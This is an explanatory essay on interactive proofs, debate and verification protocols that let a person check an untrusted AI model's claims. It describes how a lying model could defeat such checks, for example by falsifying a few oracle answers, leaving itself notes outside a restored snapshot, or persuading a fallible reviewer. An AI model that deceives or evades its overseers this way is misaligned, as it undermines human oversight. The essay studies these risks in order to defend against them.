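Suppose the model claims that two ownership charts, each showing 30 unnamed companies, have different structures. To confirm this by trial and error, the lawyer would have to check about 2.7 × 10^32 ways of matching the companies in one chart with those in the other.

Instead, she secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the charts, shuffles its companies at random, and asks the model which chart she started from. If the structures differ, a model with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled chart is equally likely to have come from either, so any answer has only a 50% chance of being right. A model that falsely claims the structures differ therefore has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 such tests.

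Computer scientists call this problem graph non-isomorphism. *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) gives it as an example where the prover needs to send only one bit in each run.

In the agreement theorems, Bob learned from Alice's estimate by ruling out every state in which an honest Alice would have said something else. The lawyer can't reason this way about a model that may be lying, but she knows how she tossed her own coin. If the charts have the same structure, nothing in her question depends on the coin, so the model can't do better than chance at guessing the toss, however clever it is.

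### The sum-check protocol

Another kind of random challenge can check a total that the verifier has no time to add up. Suppose a contract charges $1,000 for each of two deliveries that is late, and another $2,000 if both are late. Let x₁ be 1 if the first delivery is late and 0 if it isn't, and let x₂ do the same for the second. In thousands of dollars, the penalty is

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

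The penalty is 0, 1, 1 and 4 in the four possible cases, so the total is 6. Four cases are easy to add up, but 40 deliveries would give more than a trillion cases. The *sum-check protocol* checks the total by removing one variable at a time.

All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The verifier must be able to calculate g for any single pair of numbers from 0 to 100, including pairs such as (3, 20) that don't describe any deliveries.

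An honest prover starts by adding up the two cases for x₂ and leaving x₁ as a variable. This gives g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 4x + 1. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total, which they do, since 1 + 5 = 6. She then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 3, and sends it to the prover. Since 4x + 1 is 13 at x = 3, the prover now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 13.

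The second round works the same way. The honest message is g(3, x) = 7x + 3, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. The verifier picks another random number, say 20, and evaluates 7x + 3 there, which gives 143, or 42 modulo 101. No variables remain, so she calculates g(3, 20) herself, also gets 42, and accepts.

| Step | Honest prover claims 6 | Lying prover claims 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 4x + 1 | 5x + 1 |
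| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Its value at the random number 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Second message | 7x + 3 | 10x + 3 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 13 = 16 |
| Its value at the random number 20 | 42 | 1 |
| Verifier's own value of g(3, 20) | 42 | 42 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

A prover that claims the sum is 7 can't send 4x + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so it has to send a different formula, such as 5x + 1. The verifier allows only formulas of the form ax + b, because g contains no higher powers of either variable. Two different formulas of this form agree at at most one of the 101 numbers, and 5x + 1 agrees with 4x + 1 only at 0.

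If the verifier picks 0, the lie succeeds, because the prover is left with a true claim and can answer honestly from then on. If she picks any other number, the prover has to defend another false claim, in this example that the sum is 16 when it is 13. It sends 10x + 3, which agrees with the correct 7x + 3 only at 0, and she catches the lie when she picks 20.

A liar's best chance of success is 1/101 in the first round and, if that fails, 1/101 in the second. The total is 201/10,201, or about 2 percent.

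The prover must send its formula before it learns which number the verifier will pick. If it had known that she would pick 3, it could have sent 24x + 42. The values of that formula at 0 and 1 add up to 7 modulo 101, and its value at 3 is 13, the same as the honest formula's. The prover could then have answered the second round honestly, and she would have accepted the false total.

If there are n variables, none raised to a power higher than d, and a prime p replaces 101, a false total passes with probability at most nd/p. The verifier can make this probability as small as she likes by using a larger prime.

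The method also works for logical conditions. If a and b are 1 when true and 0 when false, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a and b" becomes a × b. Suppose a dispute can arise only if several conditions all hold, and the conditions depend on 30 yes-or-no circumstances. Multiplying their formulas gives a polynomial that equals 1 for each combination of circumstances that would cause a dispute and 0 for the rest. If the polynomial's values add up to 0 over all the combinations (about a billion), no dispute can arise.

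If each circumstance appears in at most ten conditions, the prover sends 30 messages of at most 11 numbers each. With arithmetic modulo a prime near 2^61, a false total passes the check less than once in a quadrillion attempts. The lawyer can therefore check a claim that something never happens, even though no single example could prove it.

### What a weak verifier can check

*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A computer can reuse memory, so it can go through all 2^400 groups of clauses in a contract while storing only one group at a time. PSPACE contains every problem in NP, and also questions about strategy, such as whether a company has an opening offer that leaves it with a good reply to anything the other side does over the next 50 moves.

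Every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. Babai, Fortnow and Lund credit this to the work of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, combined with that of Shamir. The proof extends the sum-check idea to questions of strategy, where "for every reply" becomes a product instead of a sum.

Theorists had already shown that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof. One way to see why is to consider what Goldreich and Håstad call the *game tree*, which contains every possible conversation about a claim. Each branch ends with the verifier accepting (1) or rejecting (0), and each earlier point gets its value from the points that follow it. Where the verifier speaks, the value is the average over her possible messages, because she chooses at random. Where the prover speaks, it is the highest value among its possible messages, because a liar would choose the best one. The value at the root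 is the highest probability any prover has of convincing her, which is 201/10,201 for the false total of 7.

In any interactive proof, this value is at least 2/3 for a true claim and at most 1/3 for a false one, so calculating it shows whether the claim is true. A computer can do this one branch at a time, reusing the same memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. Together, the two results show that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

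The theorem gives the verifier confidence in an answer but not the ability to find it. In the delivery example, she ends up with two short formulas and two random numbers. She can't tell from these why the total is 6 or which late deliveries cost the most. If one term of the contract changes, she needs a new proof.

In the protocol as described, an honest prover has to add up about a billion cases for 30 circumstances, which is easy for a computer, but 2^400 cases for 400 circumstances, which is too many for any machine. An existing model therefore may not be able to produce every proof the theorem guarantees. The theorem also requires the whole question to be written out as a computation. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) notes that it doesn't carry over to computations that consult an arbitrary oracle, such as human judgement.

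Interactive proofs would be unnecessary if the verifier could quickly solve every PSPACE problem herself. Nobody has proved that she can't, but in November 2026 Anthropic gave a computer-checked proof of a related result. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the result concerns sums of easily computed polynomials over all 0/1 values of some of their variables, as in the sum-check protocol. Some of these sums take more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of the input's length. But computers can also use other operations, so it is still unknown whether a fast method exists.

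### When the prover sends only a few bits

An overseer would often prefer short answers over long formulas. But short answers from an untrusted prover can provide only limited confidence, because the overseer could have guessed them.

Suppose the prover sends ten bits in total. If the verifier makes up the ten bits at random, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the answers an honest prover would have given. If false claims passed much less often than this, she could tell true claims from false ones without the prover, by guessing many times and counting how often the guesses pass. For problems she can't solve alone, each bit from the prover can therefore do little better than halve the chance of error, as it does in the test with the ownership charts.

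Goldreich and Håstad prove a broader limit by searching the game tree of possible conversations. If the two parties exchange at most 20 bits in total, the tree has only about two million positions. A computer can examine them all, using a random sample of the verifier's choices, and estimate how often the best prover would convince her. In general, if a proof needs at most c bits of communication, a randomised algorithm can solve the problem without a prover in time 2^O(c) · poly(n), where n is the input's length.

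This fits the original contract example. Naming two conflicting clauses out of 400 takes 17 bits, and the lawyer can find them without help in 79,800 comparisons. Naming a conflicting group of any size takes 400 bits, and finding one without help could mean searching 2^400 groups.

If only the prover has to be brief and the verifier's questions can be long, the limits are different and depend on whether the verifier reveals her random choices. In the sum-check protocol, she sends each random number as soon as she has picked it, so her choices are *public*. In the test with the charts, she must keep the coin toss *private*. *On quantum interactive proofs with a laconic prover* (2026) restates the result that if she asks one question consisting only of public random choices, and the answer has on the order of log n bits, she could have solved the problem efficiently without the prover.

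When the random choices are private, Goldreich and Håstad could prove only that the problem could be solved given instant answers to NP problems, which places no limit on NP problems themselves. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson closed much of that gap. The table gives the main theorems, where b is the number of bits the prover sends, m is the number of messages in both directions, and poly means some fixed power of the quantities in brackets.

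| Conditions on the proof | What it implies about the problem | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Public choices | A randomised algorithm solves it in time 2^O(b log b) · poly(n) | Goldreich and Håstad |
| Private choices | The same, if the algorithm gets instant answers to NP problems | Goldreich and Håstad |
| Private choices; true claims always pass | "No" answers have written proofs that take time 2^b · poly(n) to check | Goldreich and colleagues |
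| Private choices; true claims may sometimes fail | "No" answers have interactive proofs with O(m) messages and complexity 2^b · poly(m^m, n) | Goldreich and colleagues |

The last two theorems matter most for *NP-complete* problems, which are the hardest in NP. One example is deciding whether any set of circumstances would satisfy a list of conditions. The model can prove a "yes" by listing the circumstances. Nobody knows how to write a similarly short proof of every "no", and most theorists believe it can't be done. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs form the class coNP.

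An NP-complete problem can't have an interactive proof in which true claims always pass and the prover sends only on the order of log n bits, unless NP = coNP. If true claims can sometimes fail, such a short proof with a constant number of messages is still impossible unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy ranks problems by how many times they alternate between "some choice works" and "in every case", and a collapse would mean that alternations beyond the second level add no difficulty. So for hard problems of this kind, the lawyer can't expect clever questions to make the proof much shorter than the list of circumstances.

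Goldreich and colleagues also show which problems have proofs in which the prover sends only one bit. Suppose the verifier accepts true claims with probability at least c and false ones with probability at most s, where c and s are constants and 1 > c² > s > c/2 > 0 (for example, c = 0.9 and s = 0.5). Then the problems that have one-bit proofs are exactly those that have *statistical zero-knowledge* proofs, which reveal almost nothing beyond the truth of the claim. If s is below c/2, one-bit proofs work only for problems the verifier could efficiently solve alone.

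### Which assumptions still stand

The limits for NP-complete problems depend on two unproved assumptions, that NP ≠ coNP and that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse. Both are false if P = NP, so proving either would also prove that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes P versus NP as still open on 3 December 2026. The results that AI models found that autumn didn't overturn either assumption.

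The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It holds that the time needed to solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, must grow exponentially with the number of variables n. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II*, reports that an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, so P ≠ NP could still be true.

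One theorem in the 2002 paper by Goldreich and colleagues depends on a similar assumption. The theorem shows that a prover can establish more when more messages are allowed, provided that no two-message proof can verify the number of solutions to a logical formula in less than exponential time. The refuted hypothesis was about finding a solution rather than proving how many exist, so the theorem's assumption may still be true, but there is now less reason to rely on it.

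All the limits on short proofs apply to statistical soundness. Proofs can be far shorter if they need only computational soundness, which protects only against liars with bounded computing power. In 1992, Joe Kilian showed that every NP problem has such a proof in which the total communication grows only as a fixed power of log n. His method requires hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

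A lawyer who relies on such a proof assumes that the model can't break the hash function. Guan and colleagues question whether this assumption is prudent for overseeing AI. They cite the refuted hypothesis and a further AI-found result that builds on it, a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. Much of today's cryptography depends on this problem being hard. Neither result is about hash functions, but an overseer who relies on cryptography has to assume that the model she is checking won't make a similar discovery.

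### Without a shared language

The verifier in an interactive proof distrusts the prover but understands every message. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, studied the opposite case, in which Bob has no reason to distrust Alice but they share no language. Their Alice is an extraterrestrial, but the same difficulty could arise with a model that uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways. If two speakers used "left" and "right", and every related pair of words, with opposite meanings from each other, both might find their conversation sensible.

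Juba and Sudan therefore judge the conversation by whether Bob gets the answer to a yes-or-no problem that is too hard for him. Alice is *helpful* if some efficient questioner could reliably get the answer from her, whatever messages she has received before. Bob is *universal* if he can get the answer from every helpful Alice and if no Alice, helpful or not, leads him to a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

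They prove that a universal Bob exists for every *PSPACE-complete* problem, one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. Bob tries interpretations of Alice's language one at a time, each a short program that translates his questions and her replies. He uses the interpretation to get an answer from her and then to question her as the prover in an interactive proof of that answer. If the proof fails, he tries the next interpretation.

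The right interpretation works because, as Goldreich and Håstad note, the best possible prover needs only polynomial memory. If Alice can solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, she can therefore work out what that prover would say. A wrong interpretation will rarely mislead Bob, because soundness holds against every prover, including a badly translated one.

Suppose Alice might speak any language that an efficient, reversible translation could produce. Then, for any problem outside PSPACE, for every Bob there is a helpful Alice who misleads him, even though she would help a different questioner. If Bob both trusted and understood an all-powerful Alice, she could tell him the answer to any problem. Without a common language, he can use her help only on problems whose answers he can verify, just as if he didn't trust her.

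Bob's search can take enormously long, because the number of interpretations doubles with each additional bit of program. A 20-bit interpreter is one of about a million, and a 100-bit interpreter, which is shorter than a 13-letter word stored on a computer, is one of about 10^30. Juba and Sudan prove that Bob can't avoid this exponential search time unless he could efficiently solve PSPACE problems alone. For example, Alice might answer only people who begin with a password, which a stranger could only guess. In later work, Juba and Sudan describe this inefficiency as a principal criticism of the result. A lawyer and a language model already share most of a language, so they would have far less to search for.

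Juba and Sudan also consider an Alice who is no more powerful than Bob but has accumulated some knowledge, so she can solve some cases he can't. Bob then looks for a translation under which her replies often contain solutions he can check. This setup is closer to the position of someone questioning a real model.

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) extend the theory from computational problems to any goal. They imagine a referee who watches a user and a server and decides whether the user has achieved her goal. *Sensing* is the user's ability to approximate the referee's verdict from what she can observe. For example, a computer that doesn't know which format a printer expects can try every format, as long as it can detect what the printer does.

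Sensing is enough for the user to succeed with every helpful server. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan prove that it is also necessary for goals with a definite end.

Sensing has to work even when the server is misleading. A lawyer's growing confidence in a model's explanations doesn't meet this requirement, because a persuasive model could raise her confidence without making progress. If she asked for a formula for calculating penalties, a better signal is whether it gives the right amounts for last year's deliveries, which she can look up.

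In a long series of tasks, the universal user acts on her current interpretation before she is certain of it and changes it when she senses a failure, so wrong interpretations cause only a limited number of mistakes. With a printer, those mistakes waste some paper, but a lawyer who learned what a model meant by "sound" this way might have to sign several bad contracts first.

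## Checks that depend on human judgement

The verifier finishes the sum-check protocol by evaluating the penalty formula herself at one random point. But many of the lawyer's questions, such as whether a penalty clause is fair, depend on someone's judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Theorists treat the human judge as an *oracle*, a function that the parties can query but can't look inside. The model's claim is about a procedure that consults the oracle, such as "ask the lawyer about every clause and approve the contract if she finds them all fair". An oracle can also stand for a database or a laboratory test. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. The aim is a proof that needs only a few judgements from a human expert.

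A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold whatever the oracle answers. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and the delivery example suggests why. The verifier had to evaluate the formula at (3, 20), where the formula still has a value. A lawyer can judge whether a delivery is late (1) or on time (0), but cannot judge one whose lateness is 20. Guan and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the oracle also answers these extra questions, with values that fit a low-degree polynomial.

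### One flaw among a thousand

Earlier work had shown that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every randomly chosen oracle. That left open whether a weaker guarantee that holds only against liars with bounded computing power could still give a short check. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proved that it can't in the random oracle model (ROM), where the oracle is a function chosen uniformly at random. For some procedures of t steps, the verifier must ask the oracle on the order of t questions, no matter how many messages she exchanges with the prover. She would need about as many questions to run the procedure herself.

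Suppose a company will sign a contract only if its lawyer would find all 1,000 clauses fair. One lawyer would pass every clause, while another would object to exactly one. A dishonest model that faces the stricter lawyer can send her the same messages that an honest model would send to the lenient one. She can discover the lie only by reading the clause she would object to, and she doesn't know which one it is. Extra rounds of dialogue don't help her. Limiting the model's computing power doesn't help either, because this lie takes hardly more computation than the truth.

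Finding a single flawed clause through random checks takes a lot of work. If she may pick the same clause twice, she needs 2,995 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw, about three times the work of reading the whole contract. If she never repeats a clause, she needs 950. But if 10 percent of the clauses are flawed, 29 random checks give her the same chance of finding at least one.

The theorem covers random functions, where the answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to the next. Human judgement is more regular, since a lawyer who objects to one penalty clause will probably object to others like it. Some procedures that rely on human judgement may therefore have short checks, but a proof of this has to use some such regularity.

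### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the procedure. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a contract passes review if the lawyer would call at least 700 of its 1,000 clauses clear, but she would call only 550 clear. To make the contract appear to pass, a model has to misreport at least 150 answers. If the lawyer checks 20 answers at random, she has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported answer.

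Real procedures may do more than count the answers, so she also needs to know that the model combined them correctly. When no question depends on an earlier answer (the *non-adaptive* case), the protocol has four steps.

1. The model runs the whole procedure and records every question with its answer.
2. The model and the lawyer's computer carry out an *interactive proof of proximity*. The computer reads only a few entries of the record, and in exchange it gets a weaker guarantee, which catches only records that are far from every record that would lead to approval. This step ends with a list of entries to read and a test that they must pass.
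3. The model sends those entries. The computer applies the test, and the lawyer answers the same questions herself to see whether the recorded answers are right.
4. The model gives an ordinary interactive proof that the procedure really asks those questions. Without this step, it could replace an awkward question with an easy one and answer that honestly.

If the model's claim is false, the true record leads to rejection. By robustness, any record that leads to approval differs from the true one in more than a fraction ε of its entries. The proximity proof would therefore almost certainly reject if the computer read the true record. The last two steps make sure the entries the computer read match the true record, so a false claim rarely succeeds.

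In an *adaptive* procedure, some questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the lawyer's view of each clause might determine which clauses go to a second review. The protocol checks such a procedure backwards. The model first proves that the final verdict follows from the recorded answers, then that the second-level questions follow from the first-level answers, and finally that the first-level questions follow from the contract.

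The intermediate steps may not be robust, even if the final verdict is. Several slightly different first-level records could each pass, and each could lead to different second-level questions. The model could then choose between them after learning which entries the computer will read. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the model send a *checksum* of each level at the start. A checksum is a short summary calculated from a record, designed so that two different records can't share a checksum if both are close to the same record. This commits the model to one version of each level.

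They also give a shorter protocol that relies on cryptography. The model condenses its whole record into a short code that it can't later match to a different record without breaking a hash function. It proves that the record leads to approval, then reveals 2/ε randomly chosen entries for the lawyer to check. For ε = 0.1 that is 20 entries, and a false claim gets through each run at most half the time.

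Their last protocol doesn't need robustness, but it requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree. The model commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. If even one answer is wrong, the answer polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, so a single query at a random point almost certainly reveals the error. This would work for a database that someone has extended to a polynomial, but not for a lawyer, because the random point would usually be as meaningless to her as a lateness of 20.

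The table gives the order of each resource requirement, omitting logarithmic factors and the extra work needed to reduce errors. ℓ is the number of questions in the full procedure, n is the length of the input, D is the longest chain of dependent steps, and d is the number of levels of questions.

| Case | Liars covered | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's computing time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
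| Robust, non-adaptive | All | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, adaptive | All | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with cryptography | Bounded computing power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | Bounded computing power | 1 | n | log n |

The first two protocols save human effort more than computing time. With a million questions, ε = 0.1 and D = 50, the term εℓD is five million, more than the number of questions in the full procedure. A computer can easily do that much work, while the person answers only on the order of ten questions per level.

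### When a single judgement decides

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement because people make mistakes, so an output that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much. This is persuasive for overall ratings, such as how clearly a contract is drafted, but less so for the contracts a lawyer worries about most, where one clause accepting unlimited liability is enough to ruin the company.

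Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This guards against occasional slips but does little against a liar who can choose which answers to falsify. If five people judge each of 1,000 clauses, the liar can change the verdict on one clause by falsifying three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06 percent. With 101 people per clause, the liar must falsify 51 of 101,000 answers, or 0.05 percent. Catching the lie by random checks would still take thousands of questions. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a formal guarantee and which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

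Robustness can also depend on the case. Suppose 100 experts vote on a contract and a majority decides. If 70 approve, the result survives any 19 changed votes, but if only 51 approve, one changed vote can overturn it. Chen and colleagues require robustness for every possible input, while Guan and colleagues require it only for the input under review. Even with the narrower requirement, an overseer would have to know that the case isn't close before she could rely on a few checks.

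The overseer also needs a description of the procedure for combining the judgements. For example, if nobody can say which questions would settle whether a merger is wise, these protocols have nothing to verify. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Rewinding the model

Unlike the provers of classical theory, an AI model can be rewound. Whoever runs it can save its state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask another question, and the model will have no memory of the first. Guan and colleagues call a proof that uses this a *rewindable interactive proof*.

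Suppose a model claims to have placed three suppliers in two warehouses with no two suppliers sharing. This is impossible, but if the lawyer asks about any two suppliers in turn, the model can name different warehouses. If she instead restores the same snapshot of the model before each question, its answer about one supplier cannot depend on which other supplier she asks about, so its answers form a fixed assignment. At least two suppliers must share a warehouse in that assignment, and asking about a random pair reveals this at least a third of the time.

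The full protocol applies this to a much longer record. The model computes an encoded record of all the oracle's answers and every step of the calculation, but doesn't send it. The lawyer's computer requests entries one at a time and restores the model before each request. It uses some of these entries to check that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. It also picks some of the oracle's answers at random, and the lawyer compares them with her own. If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, so on the order of 1/ε questions are enough. For ε = 0.1 and a one-third chance of error, she answers 18 questions.

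Unlike in the earlier adaptive protocol, the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of levels. The protocol uses no cryptography and works even against liars with unlimited computing power. For most procedures, though, the verifier's computer must first read the procedure's full description once.

All of this depends on the model having no memory outside the snapshot. If it can write to a file, a web page or another model that the overseer doesn't also restore, it can leave itself a note about the earlier questions, and the guarantee fails. The overseer also has to control the machine the model runs on. A lawyer who uses a model through a vendor's website can't restore it herself, so she would have to trust the vendor to do it.

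Guan and colleagues measured how many oracle questions a verifier needs, using images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that uses only six pixels of an image and names the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. The procedure asked it about many random sets of six pixels and accepted a digit if more than half the answers named it. The full procedure ranged from 256 to 2^26 (about 67 million) oracle questions. Across this range, the verifier needed a median of about 76, with less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false claim. The median barely changed because robustness stayed at about 0.3 at every size.

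For the largest procedures, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the procedure directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long. The runs used honest provers, so they don't show how often the protocol catches lies in practice. The researchers also selected 50 images with clear majorities. They point out that for a simple majority vote the verifier doesn't need a prover, since she could estimate the result from about 76 random answers of her own. The protocol becomes useful when the procedure processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions.

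The honest prover in these theorems can consult the oracle as often as it likes, but when the oracle is the lawyer, a language model can save her time only by predicting most of her answers. If it predicts each one correctly 99 percent of the time, it will pass 76 checks only 47 percent of the time, even if the verdict is robust enough that the model's mistakes wouldn't change it. She could run more checks and allow a few mismatches, but the published protocols reject at the first mismatch.

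### Confirming an answer without seeing the evidence

Sometimes the overseer shouldn't see the evidence. An employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights, but has no right to the worker's medical records. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies whether a model can prove such a conclusion and reveal nothing else when the proof depends on an oracle. In this example, the oracle is a physician's judgement of the records.

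They proved that for some computations it can't, even if the verifier works much longer than the computation takes. The result also holds for a weaker kind of privacy, under which the verifier may learn part of the secret but can't recover all of it or find another secret that supports the same claim. It also extends to debate.

The proof uses a table of random zeros and ones, with one row for each possible secret. The model claims that some row contains only zeros. Chiesa and colleagues compare this to a company claiming to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test. Each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and a zero is a pass. Running a test requires submitting the molecule's structure, which is the secret.

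A dishonest model can pick a row at random and behave exactly as an honest model would if that row were all zeros. The verifier can expose it only by looking up an entry in that row, so a sound protocol must lead her there. But an honest model sends the same kind of messages, so the protocol also leads her to its all-zero row. In this setting, she therefore can't confirm the answer without learning the secret evidence for it.

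Suppose the physician attaches to each judgement a digital signature that anyone can verify and nobody else can forge. The model can then prove that it holds signed judgements that support the conclusion, without showing the records or the judgements. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every computation with an oracle, given standard hash functions, and that the verifier has little work to do. The method doesn't require robustness, so it also covers contracts in which one clause decides the outcome.

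The employer has to trust the physician to sign only genuine judgements and to keep the signing key secret. The physician also sees every question. Signatures make oversight harder to scale because the model can't predict them, so a person has to make every judgement that the procedure uses. If the lawyer had to sign a verdict on each of 1,000 clauses, a client could check the result quickly, but the lawyer would have to read the entire contract.

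### When the person checking makes mistakes

The protocols above define a correct answer by human judgement, so the human can't be wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that a claim is true or false regardless of what the human thinks, and that the human may make mistakes when checking it. They describe each check with three numbers.

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes if she carries out the check correctly.
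- c is the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer when the claim is true.

Allowing for her mistakes, a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

If q is 0.5 and c is 0.97, q̄ is 0.515. The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by q̄. The overseer rejects the claim if any check fails. She accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. For δ = 0.05, she needs evidence of 20, which takes five passed checks.

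The first theorem limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim to δ, however the model adapts its answers. When a claim is false, each check either sets the evidence to zero or, with probability at most q̄, divides it by q̄, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

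By the second theorem, if the review is long enough to reach the threshold, the chance that a true claim is accepted is at least the product of a × c over all the checks. Neither theorem assumes that mistakes in different rounds are independent, but the limits on a and c must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds.

Suppose a review has ten checks, the model answers adequately 98 percent of the time, and the lawyer carries out each check correctly 97 percent of the time. A true claim passes one check with probability at least 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95 percent, and passes all ten with probability at least 0.9506^10, or about 60 percent. The lawyer might therefore reject as many as four in ten sound contracts, even though she and the model rarely make mistakes. To guarantee that a true claim passes all ten checks 90 percent of the time, the product of the two rates would have to be about 0.99.

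The extra checks do make false acceptance rarer. With q = 0.5, ten checks accept at most 0.13 percent of false claims. Stopping after five raises this limit to 3.6 percent, but guarantees that at least 78 percent of true claims are accepted.

Weak checks make this trade-off far worse. If a single flaw may be hidden among 1,000 requirements and each check examines one requirement at random, q is 0.999. The lawyer then needs 3,087 passes to reduce the risk to 5 percent, and the guarantee for true claims falls to almost zero. The impossibility result already implied that she would have to do a great deal of work here, but because she can make mistakes, even that work might not get a sound contract accepted.

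Zhang and colleagues let the overseer follow her suspicions in some rounds, as long as each round has a fixed chance of using the random check. If that chance is one half and the random check catches a false claim half the time, a false claim passes each round with probability at most q = 0.75. Passing a round is then weaker evidence that the claim is true than if every round used the random check, but the guarantee holds even if her own questions never catch anything.

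The value of c is harder to justify because it has to hold for whatever the model says, including an answer designed to confuse her. A company could measure how often its lawyers make mistakes on ordinary contracts, but it couldn't tell from those figures how often they would make mistakes when a persuasive model is trying to mislead them.

### Many small checks or one large one

A person can make a mistake in one large check as easily as in several small ones. Zhang and colleagues compare the two under the same total effort. In their model, c rises with effort and expertise and falls with *cognitive load*, the amount of material the person has to read and keep in mind.

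In their example, a reviewer must decide whether one grid of numbers is the product of two others. She could multiply the two grids herself, which would give the right answer if she made no mistakes. She could also multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results, which is much less work and catches a wrong product at least half the time. She wants to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 90 percent of true ones.

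| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The full multiplication fails because it catches a false claim only if she gets one long calculation right. With five small checks, an occasional mistake does less harm because a false claim has to pass all five. But a true claim also has to pass all five, and each check gets only a fifth of the effort. To meet both targets, she must do each small check correctly about 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the large one.

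Small checks therefore have the advantage only if splitting the task makes each part much easier and each check has a good chance of catching a false claim. The loads in this example are assumptions. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would meet both targets and do better than the small checks on true claims, accepting at least 96.6 percent. Greater expertise can remove the small checks' advantage in the same way. A contract may not divide as neatly as a multiplication, because the lawyer may have to remember the definitions in clause 2 every time she reads another clause.

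Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model defended an answer and another played the verifier. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broader set of expert questions. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the researchers told the first model to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. No people took part, so the simulations provide no estimate of c for a human reviewer.

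## Adding a second model that argues the other side

The lawyer has to read almost the whole contract to find one unfair clause among 1,000 by random checks. If a second model knows which clause is unfair and names it, she needs to read only that one. In a *debate*, two models, Alice and Bob, take turns making statements about a question, and a judge decides who wins. Training rewards each model for winning and penalises it for losing, so it favours models that expose each other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and leaves it to experiments to show where that is true.

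### Narrowing a claim to one point

Suppose a contract covers 40 deliveries, and Alice states the total penalty over the trillion or so combinations of late and on-time deliveries. The lawyer can't add up that many penalties, so Alice has to give two subtotals, one for the combinations in which the first delivery is late and one for the rest. The lawyer checks that they add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that subtotal according to the second delivery, and so on.

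After 40 rounds, Alice and Bob are arguing about a single combination, and the lawyer works out its penalty herself. Her only other work was 40 additions. If Alice told the truth throughout, she wins no matter which subtotals Bob picks. *AI safety via debate* uses the same method to count the primes below a very large number.

A debate follows one line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses. In an example about holidays, Alice recommends Alaska, Bob answers that Bali is better, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead, she would have lost, because Bali was enough to show that Alaska wasn't the best choice. The judge can therefore reach a verdict quickly, but she learns little about holidays.

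### Why debate reaches PSPACE

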